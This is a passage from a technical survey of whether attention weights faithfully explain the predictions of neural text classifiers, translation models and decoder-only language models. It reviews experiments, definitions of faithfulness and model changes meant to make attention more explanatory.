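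Sun and Lu trained a separate model for each setting of λ, and the most extreme settings show what an encoder adds. A very small λ makes the softmax put almost all the weight on one position, while a very large λ makes the weights nearly uniform.

| Scaling factor λ | SST, no encoder | SST, LSTM | IMDB, no encoder | IMDB, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (one position) | 55.3% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 87.7% |
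| 10 | 82.2% | 81.7% | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| 10,000 (all positions equally) | 79.6% | 81.4% | 89.3% | 88.4% |

Without an encoder, a model that uses only one word does little better than guessing. With an LSTM, a single hidden state can represent most of a film review, and accuracy on IMDB varies by less than a point between the two extremes. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little, but the drop without an encoder is far too large to be chance.

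Sun and Lu's distinction between scores and weights also explains some odd heatmaps. In the SST text "is this progress", all three words have negative attention scores. The softmax gave "progress" the largest weight because its score was the least negative. A heatmap would make the word look important, even though its weight is the largest only because the other two words scored even lower.

*Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020) found a similar pattern in models with self-attention. The study traced attention back through the layers to the words and compared the results with people's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant each word is. On average, strongly pleasant and unpleasant words received more attention, while stop words such as "the" received little. These averages describe what a model has learned about its vocabulary, but they don't show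 whether the weights in a particular review identify the words behind the model's prediction for that review.

### Translation, word by word

Researchers had long read attention in translation as word alignment, taking the source word with the most attention as the origin of the translated word. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar tested this reading in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), using a recurrent model that translates German into English. Its decoder, the part that writes the translation, computes a new query before each word and chooses from 50,000 possible words or symbols.

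At each step, the experimenters changed the attention weights and checked whether the decoder still chose the same word. They restored the original translation before the next step so that one changed word could not affect the rest. They counted function words such as "the" and "is" separately from content words such as "people", and treated the end-of-sentence marker as a function word.

| Change to the attention weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
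|---|---|---|
| Shuffled so that another position is on top | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Top position removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three changes | 68% | 21% |
| All the weight on the top position | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, the rest shared equally | 86% | 86% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention cannot reliably explain the model's choices. In one example, the model translated "verfügbar" as "accessible", and it still produced that word when they took all attention away from "verfügbar" and gave most of it to "alle" ("everyone"). The two words are adjacent in the German sentence, so the hidden state at "alle" may well have contained information about "verfügbar".

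The results for content words are more favourable to attention than their conclusion suggests. Removing the position with the most attention changed 85% of content words, and putting all the weight on it preserved 83%. That position was therefore usually both needed for the word and nearly enough to produce it. The three changes are crude and a proper search would find more alternatives, so 21% is a minimum. But shuffling is just as crude, and it barely changed the output for many of Jain and Wallace's film reviews.

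The heatmap is much less informative for function words, because the decoder can often predict "of" or "the" from what it has already written. Some content words also seem to be predictable from the preceding ones. The word "course" survived in 87% of its occurrences and "thank" in 83%, presumably as parts of "of course" and "thank you". When the experimenters set all weights to zero, however, only commas survived, so the decoder needs some information about the source sentence even to produce function words.

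The end-of-sentence marker survived in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that special units in the network track the translation's length. They warn developers not to use attention to find out why a translation stops too early, a common cause of missing text. Their later paper, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021), turned tests of this kind into a measure of faithfulness.

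### What makes an output sensitive to attention

Function words and content words come from the same model, with the same varying query and the same 50,000 possible outputs, so neither property is enough to make a prediction depend on the attention weights. It also matters whether the model can get the decisive information another way. The decoder can often predict "the" from the words already written, but to predict "accessible" it needs the source sentence, which it reaches mainly through attention. Similarly, a BiLSTM may have copied the evidence in a film review to dozens of positions, whereas the evidence in the diabetes notes may be available only near the few words that indicate the disease.

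It is still harder to change the attention weights without changing the output when there are many possible outputs. With two classes, new weights preserve the decision if they keep the score on the same side of zero, whereas in translation they have to keep one word ahead of 49,999 others. The training sentences also have at most 50 tokens, while the hidden states have hundreds of entries, so the weights are normally identifiable, meaning that only one set of weights produces a given average of the hidden states. The model can still output a word such as "the" from many different averages.

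The existing studies are a weak test of these conditions because most of them concern text classification. Bibal and colleagues list 28 works in the debate by task and model. Of the 22 listed with both, 15 study text classification, two cover translation, and only one uses a decoder-only language model, GPT-2. Bibal and colleagues also note that few works examine attention with several heads.

Bibal and colleagues consider attention more promising as an explanation for questions of grammar. Kevin Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that attend from verbs to their direct objects, or from nouns to their determiners. Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov found that certain groups of heads in GPT-2 attend to particular parts of speech. Bibal and colleagues call these global explanations, because they describe what a head generally does. The dispute is mostly about local explanations, which are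 about why a model made one prediction. A head that reliably attends to direct objects may have had no influence on a given prediction.

### Language models that generate text

In a decoder-only model such as GPT-2 or Llama, the prompt and the answer form a single sequence, and the model computes new queries for every token it generates. LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 512 sets of attention weights for each new token. Dangal and Shakya point out that earlier studies mostly tested encoder models on classification. Their own experiment with redirected attention was inconclusive.

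The gate argument fails for these models because the query always varies. The distinction between single texts and text pairs is also less clear, because a passage and a question about it are in the same sequence. The hidden states of later tokens can combine information from both long before the last layer.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested how well the last layer's raw attention ranks the tokens of a prompt by importance. In one test, they removed tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the model's answer flipped. The numbers below are areas under the resulting curves, roughly the average share of flipped answers, so a higher number means a better ranking.

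| Model and task | Random order | Gradient × input | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, film reviews (IMDb) | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.257 |
| Llama 8B, single sentences (SST2) | 0.287 | 0.306 | 0.331 |
| Llama 8B, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 0.229 | 0.296 | 0.239 |
| Mistral 7B, film reviews (IMDb) | 0.189 | 0.195 | 0.272 |
| Mistral 7B, single sentences (SST2) | 0.290 | 0.284 | 0.355 |
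| Mistral 7B, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 0.234 | 0.302 | 0.278 |

On sentiment tasks, attention does better than the gradient, which hardly improves on a random order. On questions about a passage, the gradient does better, and Llama's attention is close to random. This is the opposite of what one would expect from applying Vashishth and colleagues' division of tasks to these models, which would have attention do better on the task that relates two texts. This is possibly because the model compares the question with the passage in earlier layers and the last layer only collects the result. Testing this would require attention from the other layers.

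Deleting tokens produces unfamiliar texts, so other researchers had devised a softer test. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score and measures how much the probabilities of the next token change. Huang and Chan found that methods with higher average scores do better on this test because they keep more of the text, whether or not they keep the right tokens. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17, and random scores did more than twice as well.

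Their correction raises all of a method's scores sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that each method is expected to keep the same share π of the n tokens:

(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

The test is repeated for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. When the test kept the important tokens, attention averaged 0.49 and 0.46 on the two models, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores, and did about as well as the gradient methods. When the test removed the important tokens, attention averaged 0.77 and 0.51, almost the same as the 0.78 and 0.50 for random scores. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, attention was clearly better than random in both versions of the test, and it had the best average of all methods when the important tokens were kept. So even for one definition of attention importance, the result depends on the model, the task and whether the test keeps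 or removes the important tokens.

In another version, Huang and Chan held all attention weights at their values from the original prompt, much as Jain and Wallace had done when computing gradients. The altered tokens could then change what the heads passed on, but not where they attended. Several methods consistently did better than raw attention. Huang and Chan conclude from this that some attended words have little effect on the output.

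They also propose a method that multiplies pre-softmax attention scores by the value vectors and a gradient. It had the best average on both smaller models when the test removed important tokens. However, they used performance on the same kind of test to choose how many layers to include for each dataset and model, which gives their method an advantage.

Unlike a classifier's label, a token in a longer answer can depend on tokens the model has already generated. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that existing methods ignore this dependence and link each generated token directly to the prompt. Suppose a prompt says that Tom has 3 apples and buys 2 more, and the model writes "That makes 5" and then "The answer is 5". If 90% of the influence on the last "5" comes from the first "5" and 5% from each number in the prompt,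 a heatmap of the prompt will be almost white. But if half the influence on the first "5" came from each number, adding the direct and indirect influence gives each number 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 50%.

Walker and Ewetz build a graph of such influences, in which each token depends only on earlier ones and the shares of influence it receives from them sum to 1. They then add up the contributions along all paths. They report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% across several models, datasets and attribution methods. But because the shares, like attention weights, can't be negative, the graph cannot show that an earlier token made the generated token less likely.

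## Exclusive, faithful or plausible: what each side means by explanation

By the end of 2019, both sides accepted that very different attention weights can often produce nearly the same prediction. They still disagreed about whether attention explains the prediction, because they expected different things of an explanation.

### The argument from exclusivity

Leaving the correlations aside, Jain and Wallace's case against attention comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

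1. If the attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, very different weights would have led to a different prediction.
2. For many texts, very different weights lead to nearly the same prediction.
3. So for those texts, the attention weights do not faithfully explain the prediction.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to how Jain and Wallace had established premise 2, but the results from their own trained adversaries supported a weaker version of it. The remaining point of dispute is premise 1, the requirement they call exclusivity.

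Jain and Wallace offer little argument for premise 1. They treat it as "an intuitive property of explanations" that moving the attention to very different words should change the output. Suppose a calculator adds 2 and 3 and shows 5. It would also have shown 5 for 1 and 4, but it still got 5 by adding 2 and 3. It would be wrong, however, to say that it showed 5 because the numbers were 2 and 3 rather than 1 and 4. Exclusivity is therefore too strict a requirement for a claim about how the model got its output, but a fair one for a claim about what made the difference. Jain and Wallace mostly had the latter in mind, as they conclude that one can't say a model made a prediction because it attended to its input in a specific way.

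Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that people use attention as "an explanation; not the explanation", so the existence of another explanation doesn't make the given one false or meaningless. They cite Cynthia Rudin, who defines an explanation as a plausible reconstruction of a decision, which need not be faithful. They also cite Mark Riedl, who compares explanation to the way people justify their past actions with a story that fits, even if it doesn't describe what happened in their brains. Under these definitions, several explanations can coexist, so exclusivity is irrelevant. Testing plausibility would require asking people whether the explanations are convincing, which Jain and Wallace didn't do.

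Wiegreffe and Pinter also cite Zachary Lipton, who considers part of a model transparent if it corresponds to something people can understand. They think attention offers partial transparency in this sense because a weighted average of hidden states is easy to understand.

Jain and Wallace, however, wanted to know how far each word was responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement for this purpose, and say they wrote their adversarial training procedure to test it properly. This concession covers most of Jain and Wallace's claim, since they had said from the start that they were testing faithful explanations. Rudin's and Riedl's definitions support a different use of attention. The reply that attention is only one explanation among several is stronger when a prediction has several causes.

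### When two sentences each suffice

This example uses an invented three-sentence review and a two-class model that attends to whole sentences. The table shows the score θ · hₜ that the classifier gets from each sentence, alongside two possible sets of attention weights.

| Sentence | θ · hₜ | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting is dreadful. | −4 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The plot makes no sense. | −4 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
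| The music is lovely. | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both sets of weights give a score of −3.7 and a probability of 0.024 that the review is favourable, although the JSD between them is 0.46. Suppose the model uses weights A, so its heatmap highlights the acting and leaves the plot almost white.

A reader could correctly conclude from this heatmap that the sentence about the acting accounts for nearly all of the score (−3.6 of −3.7). The sentence is also enough for a negative verdict, because the score would be −4 with all the attention on it. But the reader would be wrong to conclude that the verdict depends on it. If we erase it and rescale the other two weights, the score is −1, which is still negative. The heatmap is therefore incomplete, but it is false only if the reader takes it as a full list of the reasons.

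Jain and Wallace anticipated this case, acknowledging that if attention gives sufficient but not exhaustive reasons, their search may find other valid explanations. They say that incomplete reasons may be acceptable for some uses and problematic for others, but they would prefer a model that highlights all the reasons. For example, suppose the bail program from the first section reads a prisoner's file containing two passages that would each lead it to advise against bail, one about earlier convictions and one that indicates race. A heatmap that highlights only the convictions could persuade an auditor that race played no part.

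Jain and Wallace's own example is different, because "was" is not a reason to dislike a film. If the hidden state at "was" supports a negative verdict, the encoder must have carried evidence there from other words. In that case, a heatmap that highlights "was" is misleading about which words supported the verdict, so it is not a second valid explanation.

### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers who test faithfulness rely on three assumptions, usually without stating them. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse these assumptions themselves.

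| Assumption | Content | Tests of attention that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | Trained adversaries; random seeds |
| Prediction | On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar | Shuffled weights; adversarial weights for single texts |
| Linearity | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently | Erasing attended positions; correlation with gradients and deletion |

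Jacovi and Goldberg themselves classify the adversarial experiments and erasure this way. The random seeds and the correlation test follow the same logic. Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform weights and guide test don't fit neatly under any of the three, because they measure whether attention is useful for a task rather than how a model reached a particular prediction.

The model assumption fails in simple cases. Suppose that "waste" and "boring" always occur together in a set of reviews. A model that relies only on "waste" and a model that relies only on "boring" will make the same predictions for different reasons, so faithful explanations of them must differ. By the model assumption, a method that explained both models correctly would count as unfaithful. A trained adversary with a different heatmap is therefore evidence against attention only if it reaches its predictions the same way as the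 original model.

Under the prediction assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Strictly speaking, attention can't fail this test on a single text, because the trained model produces only one heatmap for it. Jain and Wallace got a second heatmap by overwriting the attention weights. Their argument depends on counting it as a possible explanation of the original prediction, a step Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected.

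The three-sentence review violates the linearity assumption. Erasing the sentence about the plot hardly changes the score, and erasing the one about the acting doesn't change the decision. Erasing both raises the score to 2, which changes the decision to favourable.

Other researchers have since split erasure into two measures, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe as a generalisation of it. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the highest-ranked parts of the input are removed. Sufficiency is how well those parts alone preserve the output. The sentence about the acting does very well on sufficiency, since on its own it gives a probability of 0.018 instead of 0.024. It does less well on comprehensiveness, since without it the probability rises only to 0.27. The two measures correspond to the two conclusions a reader might draw from the heatmap.

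None of these tests relies on people's opinions of an explanation, which measure only plausibility. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to judge faithfulness. Such labels reflect what the model should do, whereas a faithful explanation must also account for its mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn researchers not to trust a method just because it is supposedly interpretable by design, as people said attention was before anyone had tested it.

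### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers mostly use these assumptions to find a counterexample and then declare a method unfaithful. They consider this unproductive because an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning and will differ from it on some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead for measures of how faithful a method is. Such a measure could apply to a particular model and task, a group of similar inputs, or a single text.

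The largest JSD that Jain and Wallace's search finds for a text is already a graded measure of this kind. Wiegreffe and Pinter had reached a similar view by April 2020, when they cautioned against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encouraged researchers to run the tests on their own tasks.

A graded measure still depends on the assumptions. If a heatmap scores 0.8 on an erasure test, that score is reliable only to the extent that words contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg also leave open how faithful an explanation needs to be. A heatmap that is wrong in one case out of ten is probably good enough for a developer looking for bugs, but not for a judge deciding on bail.

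### What people's ratings can show

If plausibility is the goal, people's opinions are the right evidence. The best-known study of the plausibility of attention in text is *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018), published a year before the debate began. Sarah Wiegreffe later replied to Jain and Wallace. The 2018 paper's model, CAML, predicts which of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes apply to a hospital discharge note, using a convolutional encoder and separate attention weights for each code.

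The researchers drew 100 predicted codes at random and extracted the four-word phrase with the most attention for each, along with five words on either side. They also extracted snippets using three other methods. Two of these used the internal weights of other models, a convolutional network without attention and a logistic regression. The third picked the phrase most similar to the code's official description. One physician, who didn't know which method had produced which snippet, marked all those that adequately explained the code.

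| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (CAML) | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues conclude that attention identifies meaningful explanations. With 100 codes, though, a share of 46% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so even attention's lead over logistic regression could be due to chance. The study also used only one physician, so it can't show whether other physicians would agree.

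The method based on code descriptions doesn't use the model, so it can't be a faithful account of the model's reasoning, yet the physician found its snippets about as informative as those from attention. It had an advantage, because the researchers left out cases where no phrase in the note resembled the description, about 12% of the note-code pairs in the test set. Even so, this kind of rating can't show whether a snippet explains the model or is only a relevant passage in the note.

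A poor rating is also weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. For one patient with systolic heart failure, attention highlighted a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician didn't mark as informative. The model may still have relied on that passage, since leaking valves and heart failure often occur together. If so, the heatmap would be faithful and would show that the model uses indirect evidence.

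Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, point out that the study is hard to replicate. They used a classifier in place of the physician and compared attention with a proxy, a set of linear models that use a note's word counts to imitate the predictions of a CAML variant. The classifier approved 65 of 99 snippets from the proxy and 48 from the CAML variant's attention. This is weak evidence about what physicians think, because the classifier's probabilities were not calibrated and it approved only 38 snippets from the code-description method, which the physician had rated as highly as attention.

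Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the proxy "quite faithful" because its predictions resemble the original model's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.61. This again relies on the model assumption. A linear model can reproduce many of a neural network's predictions without using the same words, so its explanations may be more plausible but still describe a different computation.

Other studies compare attention with where people look. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sood, Tannert and colleagues, 2020) compares the eye movements of 23 participants with the attention of models that answer questions about a text. For LSTMs and convolutional networks, attention more similar to people's was associated with better performance. XLNet, a transformer, performed best but showed no such relationship, so human-like attention is not necessary for good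 answers. The study doesn't test faithfulness, because a model may rely on words that people skip, and faithful attention would then differ from theirs.

Ratings and eye tracking are still useful for finding out whether people can understand an explanation, which matters because a faithful explanation made up of thousands of numbers would help nobody.

### A definition from 2026

A more exact definition of faithfulness comes from Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to be interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define it relative to a set of interventions, such as hiding a word, and a tolerance ξ. An explanation is faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that it predicts the effect of every intervention in the set to within the tolerance:

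|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here ℓ is the model's pre-softmax score for an output, Δℓ is the change observed after the intervention, and Δ̂ℓ is the change predicted from the explanation alone. The second condition, validity, is that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or internal states. Otherwise the observed change may only reflect how the model handles unfamiliar inputs or states.

Raw attention weights do badly on agreement, because a weight can't be compared with a change in the score without a rule that converts one into the other. In the three-sentence review, the plot and the music both have a weight of 0.05, but erasing the plot raises the score by 0.016 and erasing the music lowers it by 0.30. Any rule based on the weight alone gives the same predicted change for both, so it must be off by at least 0.16 for one of them. A tolerance of 0.2 would allow that error, but the tolerance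 would have to be larger for texts where sentences with equal weights differ more in their effect on the score.

Multiplying each weight by its position's score helps, because the product aₜ(θ · hₜ) exactly predicts what happens if we set that weight to zero and leave the others unchanged. But the remaining weights then sum to less than 1, which never happens in training, so this intervention fails the validity condition. Rescaling the weights brings the average closer to those the classifier was trained on, but the prediction is no longer exact. For the sentence about the acting, the product predicts a rise of 3.6, while the actual rise after rescaling is 2.7.

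Validity is also a problem for attention's critics. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for shuffled or adversarial weights, so Jain and Wallace's replacements wouldn't count as proper tests under this definition. This is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that the weights shouldn't be treated as independent of the rest of the model. But the definition doesn't vindicate attention either, because whoever presents a heatmap must name the interventions whose effects it is supposed to predict and show that it predicts them.

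The definition implies a limited form of exclusivity, though it does not mention it. If two explanations both predict the effect of an intervention to within ξ, their predictions can differ by at most 2ξ, so two faithful explanations must nearly agree about the same intervention. They can still highlight different words if they concern different interventions, such as removing a sentence and keeping only that sentence. Explanations of different models do not have to agree either. Madsen and colleagues point out that models with identical performance can work very differently inside, which contradicts the model assumption.

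For a model to be inherently interpretable, they add three further conditions:

- *Nativeness*: the explanation must use quantities that take part in computing the output. Attention weights clearly meet this condition.
- *Interpretation*: the description people see must accurately reflect what each quantity encodes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. A heatmap has the same problem if it labels a hidden state "film" when that hidden state also carries "not good".
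- *Coverage*: the explanation must account for a minimum share of the prediction and report what is left over. An attention heatmap doesn't report any remainder.

Guide Labs wrote this definition to present its own model, Steerling-8B, and it suits the model well. The model learns by filling in hidden words, so hiding a word gives it the kind of input it was trained on. Part of the fit is also automatic, because Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in the score when that word is hidden. For single words, the predicted and observed changes are therefore the same by definition.

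Changing several words at once is a more demanding test, and measures based on single removals can also fail it. In the three-sentence review, erasing the acting raises the score by 2.7, and erasing the plot raises it by 0.016. Adding these gives a predicted rise of about 2.7 for erasing both, but the actual rise is 5.7.

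## Training and design changes meant to make attention faithful

Several research groups have tried to make attention a better explanation by changing the model, each with its own view of what goes wrong in ordinary models. To judge the results, we need to know what training rewarded, because a model rewarded for the same quantity that a test measures will do well on that test even if its heatmaps are no more accurate than before.

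### Making hidden states less alike

If the hidden states of a text all point in much the same direction, the output hardly depends on how the model weights them. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measure this similarity by conicity, the average cosine of the angle between each hidden state and the mean h̄ of all T hidden states:

conicity = (1/T) Σₜ (hₜ · h̄) / (‖hₜ‖ ‖h̄‖)

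Conicity is 1 if all the hidden states point the same way. Ordinary LSTMs had a conicity between 0.43 and 0.77 on the 12 datasets tested, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

They proposed two remedies. The orthogonal LSTM computes a hidden state ĥₜ as usual and then removes the part of it that lies along the sum m of all earlier hidden states:

hₜ = ĥₜ − [(ĥₜ · m) / (m · m)] m

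For example, if m is (2, 0) and ĥₜ is (3, 1), the model keeps only (0, 1). The diversity LSTM leaves the encoder unchanged and adds λ times the conicity to the training loss, with λ = 0.5 on most datasets. The table compares their accuracy with that of an ordinary LSTM and a model that transforms each word separately.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No mixing | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, diversity |
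|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| IMDB | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 88.3% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Amazon | 93.7% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 87.9% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 92.3% | 92.0% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| CNN | 63.1% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 37.4% | 0.45 | 0.06 |

On SST, the altered LSTMs do no better than the model without mixing, so there is little reason to use them for that dataset. On Amazon and CNN, they keep most of the benefit of an encoder.

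In the altered models, shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more than in the ordinary LSTM, and erasing positions in order of attention flipped decisions sooner. The shuffling result follows almost directly from the training target. If every hidden state has length 1, conicity equals ‖h̄‖, the length of their unweighted average. On IMDB, training shrinks that length from 0.69 to 0.08. Averaged over many shuffles, the classifier's input is h̄, which is now close to zero whatever the review contains, so a confident prediction will usually not stay confident.

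Mohankumar and colleagues also ran a test that the diversity LSTM had not been trained to pass. They trained a separate program to select a few words from each text from which the model could still predict the label. On IMDB, the words selected for the ordinary LSTM made up 22% of the text and received 47% of the attention. For the diversity LSTM, they made up 17% of the text and received 76% of the attention. Across the eight classification datasets, attention to the selected words rose by about half. The evidence from Amazon is weak, because attention rose only from 35% to 40% while the selected words grew from 16% to 24% of the text.

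Attention's Pearson correlation with gradients also rose on every dataset except SNLI, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Annotators preferred the new heatmaps on all four datasets they judged, though their preference is evidence only of plausibility.

However, low conicity does not ensure that a hidden state represents the word at its position. The hidden state at "film" can point in a different direction from the other hidden states and still carry the information "not good".

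### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder tried to prevent this. A classifier is rewarded only for correct labels, so its encoder has no reason to preserve the word at each position. They gave it one in several ways. Two methods supply the word directly, by appending the word vector to the hidden state or adding it. A third, called tying, penalises the distance between the two:

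(δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − xₜ‖²

where δ sets the strength of the penalty. The fourth hides 15% of the words and trains the encoder to fill them in while it also learns to classify.

The table shows F1 with additive attention and, in brackets, how many points the trained model lost when the experimenters shuffled its weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Word vector appended | Tying | Filling in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
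| SST | 84.2 (5.0) | 83.7 (4.7) | 83.5 (18.0) | 82.8 (15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (3.9) | 95.9 (2.6) | 95.0 (14.6) | 95.2 (6.6) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (13.4) | 88.3 (14.0) | 87.1 (43.3) | 87.5 (26.5) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (14.1) | 91.3 (28.2) | 91.4 (43.2) | 91.5 (66.0) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (22.4) | 92.8 (22.2) | 91.3 (27.6) | 89.7 (37.7) |

Tying and training the model to fill in words each lower performance by at most 2.7 points and make the predictions depend much more on the attention weights. Appending the word vector makes a clear difference only on 20 Newsgroups, presumably because the classifier can ignore the copy and keep using the mixed part of the hidden state.

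Tying instead changes the hidden states that attention mixes. On SST, it lowered the average probability that the classifier gives the correct label from one hidden state from 0.71 to 0.59. The hidden states at most positions now barely favor one label over another, so the model has to put its attention weight on the few that do.

Tutek and Šnajder also estimated the mutual information between hidden states and word vectors, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Tying raised it from 2.3 to 4.9 on SST, but tying explicitly rewards hidden states that resemble their word vectors, so the increase mostly shows that the training worked. Adding the word vector raised it to 5.1, although adding and appending the vector otherwise gave similar results. A hidden state can evidently preserve information about its word without making the prediction depend on where the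 attention lies.

The shuffling test is more independent, since none of these methods trains on shuffled weights. It shows that the weights matter more than before, but not that the largest ones fall on the words that matter most. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that their changes are not sufficient. They recommend testing on texts in which people have marked the relevant words, though such a test would again measure plausibility.

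### A learned score for every word

George Chrysostomou and Nikolaos Aletras left the encoder unchanged and added information that doesn't depend on context. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, each word w in the vocabulary has a score s(w), which the model learns during training and uses to scale the hidden state:

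c = Σₜ aₜ s(wₜ) hₜ

In the simplest version, the model learns one number per word and multiplies it by the sum of the entries in the word's vector. A second version learns a separate weight for each entry, and a third passes the scaled entries through a small convolutional network. The idea comes from easy-to-interpret classifiers that add up one weight per word.

The next table shows the results for the simplest version, averaged over five encoders (including BERT) and five datasets. The first two columns of figures give the share of decisions that flipped when the researchers deleted the top-ranked word. The last two give the average share of words they had to delete before the decision flipped.

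| Ranking and attention type | Flips, no word scores | Flips, word scores | Words deleted, no word scores | Words deleted, word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, additive | 8.4% | 7.3% | 44% | 39% |
| Attention, dot-product | 5.4% | 4.3% | 60% | 52% |
| Gradient × attention, additive | 11.7% | 14.0% | 32% | 17% |
| Gradient × attention, dot-product | 8.2% | 11.8% | 41% | 21% |

Plain attention became worse at finding the most important word and improved only modestly at ranking all the words in the text. The large gains were in attention multiplied by its gradient.

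The difference follows from the formula. In a two-class model, a position now contributes aₜ s(wₜ)(θ · hₜ) to the score, so a heatmap of aₜ omits s(wₜ) as well as θ · hₜ. The gradient with respect to aₜ is s(wₜ)(θ · hₜ), which includes both factors. The word score s(wₜ) can also be negative, so a heavily attended word may move the score in the opposite direction from θ · hₜ.

The word scores usually did little harm to performance. With an LSTM on SST, F1 rose from about 0.75 to 0.79, though with BERT it fell by about 0.02. Training used only the texts' labels, so it did not target decision flips.

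Chrysostomou and Aletras also claim that their explanations beat leave-one-out importance, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Gradient × attention needed fewer deletions to flip a decision than all three in 40 of 50 combinations of dataset, encoder and attention type. However, they ran it on models with word scores and ran the other methods on models without them. In most cases, adding word scores also reduced the deletions the other methods needed, so some of the advantage comes from a model that is easier to flip. Finding the best ranking requires comparing them all on the same model.

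### Attention with exact zeros

A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every word retains some attention. André Martins and Ramón Astudillo proposed an alternative in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), and described the resulting selection of words as more interpretable. Given the scores e₁, …, e_T, sparsemax returns the set of weights closest to them:

sparsemax(e) = the p that minimises ‖p − e‖², where pₜ ≥ 0 and Σₜ pₜ = 1

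The solution subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

aₜ = max(0, eₜ − τ)

where τ is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. Suppose the words in "a waste of time" have scores of 0, 0.75, −0.25 and 0.25. The threshold is then 0, and the weights are 0, 0.75, 0 and 0.25, whereas a softmax would give 0.19, 0.41, 0.15 and 0.25. With the larger scores from the first section (0, 3, −1 and 1), the threshold is 2 and "waste" gets all the attention.

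Ben Peters, Vlad Niculae and André Martins point out in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) that softmax and sparsemax both favour high-scoring positions and differ only in an added term that rewards spreading the weight. In softmax, that term is the entropy −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ, whose slope becomes infinite as a weight approaches zero, so every position gets some positive weight, however low its score. Sparsemax uses a quadratic term with a finite slope, so a position with a low enough score gets zero weight.

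Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether these zeros make heatmaps better explanations. They trained BiLSTMs and small transformers with both functions and computed Kendall's tau between attention and gradient importance, separately for the words and the hidden states.

| Model and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
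|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

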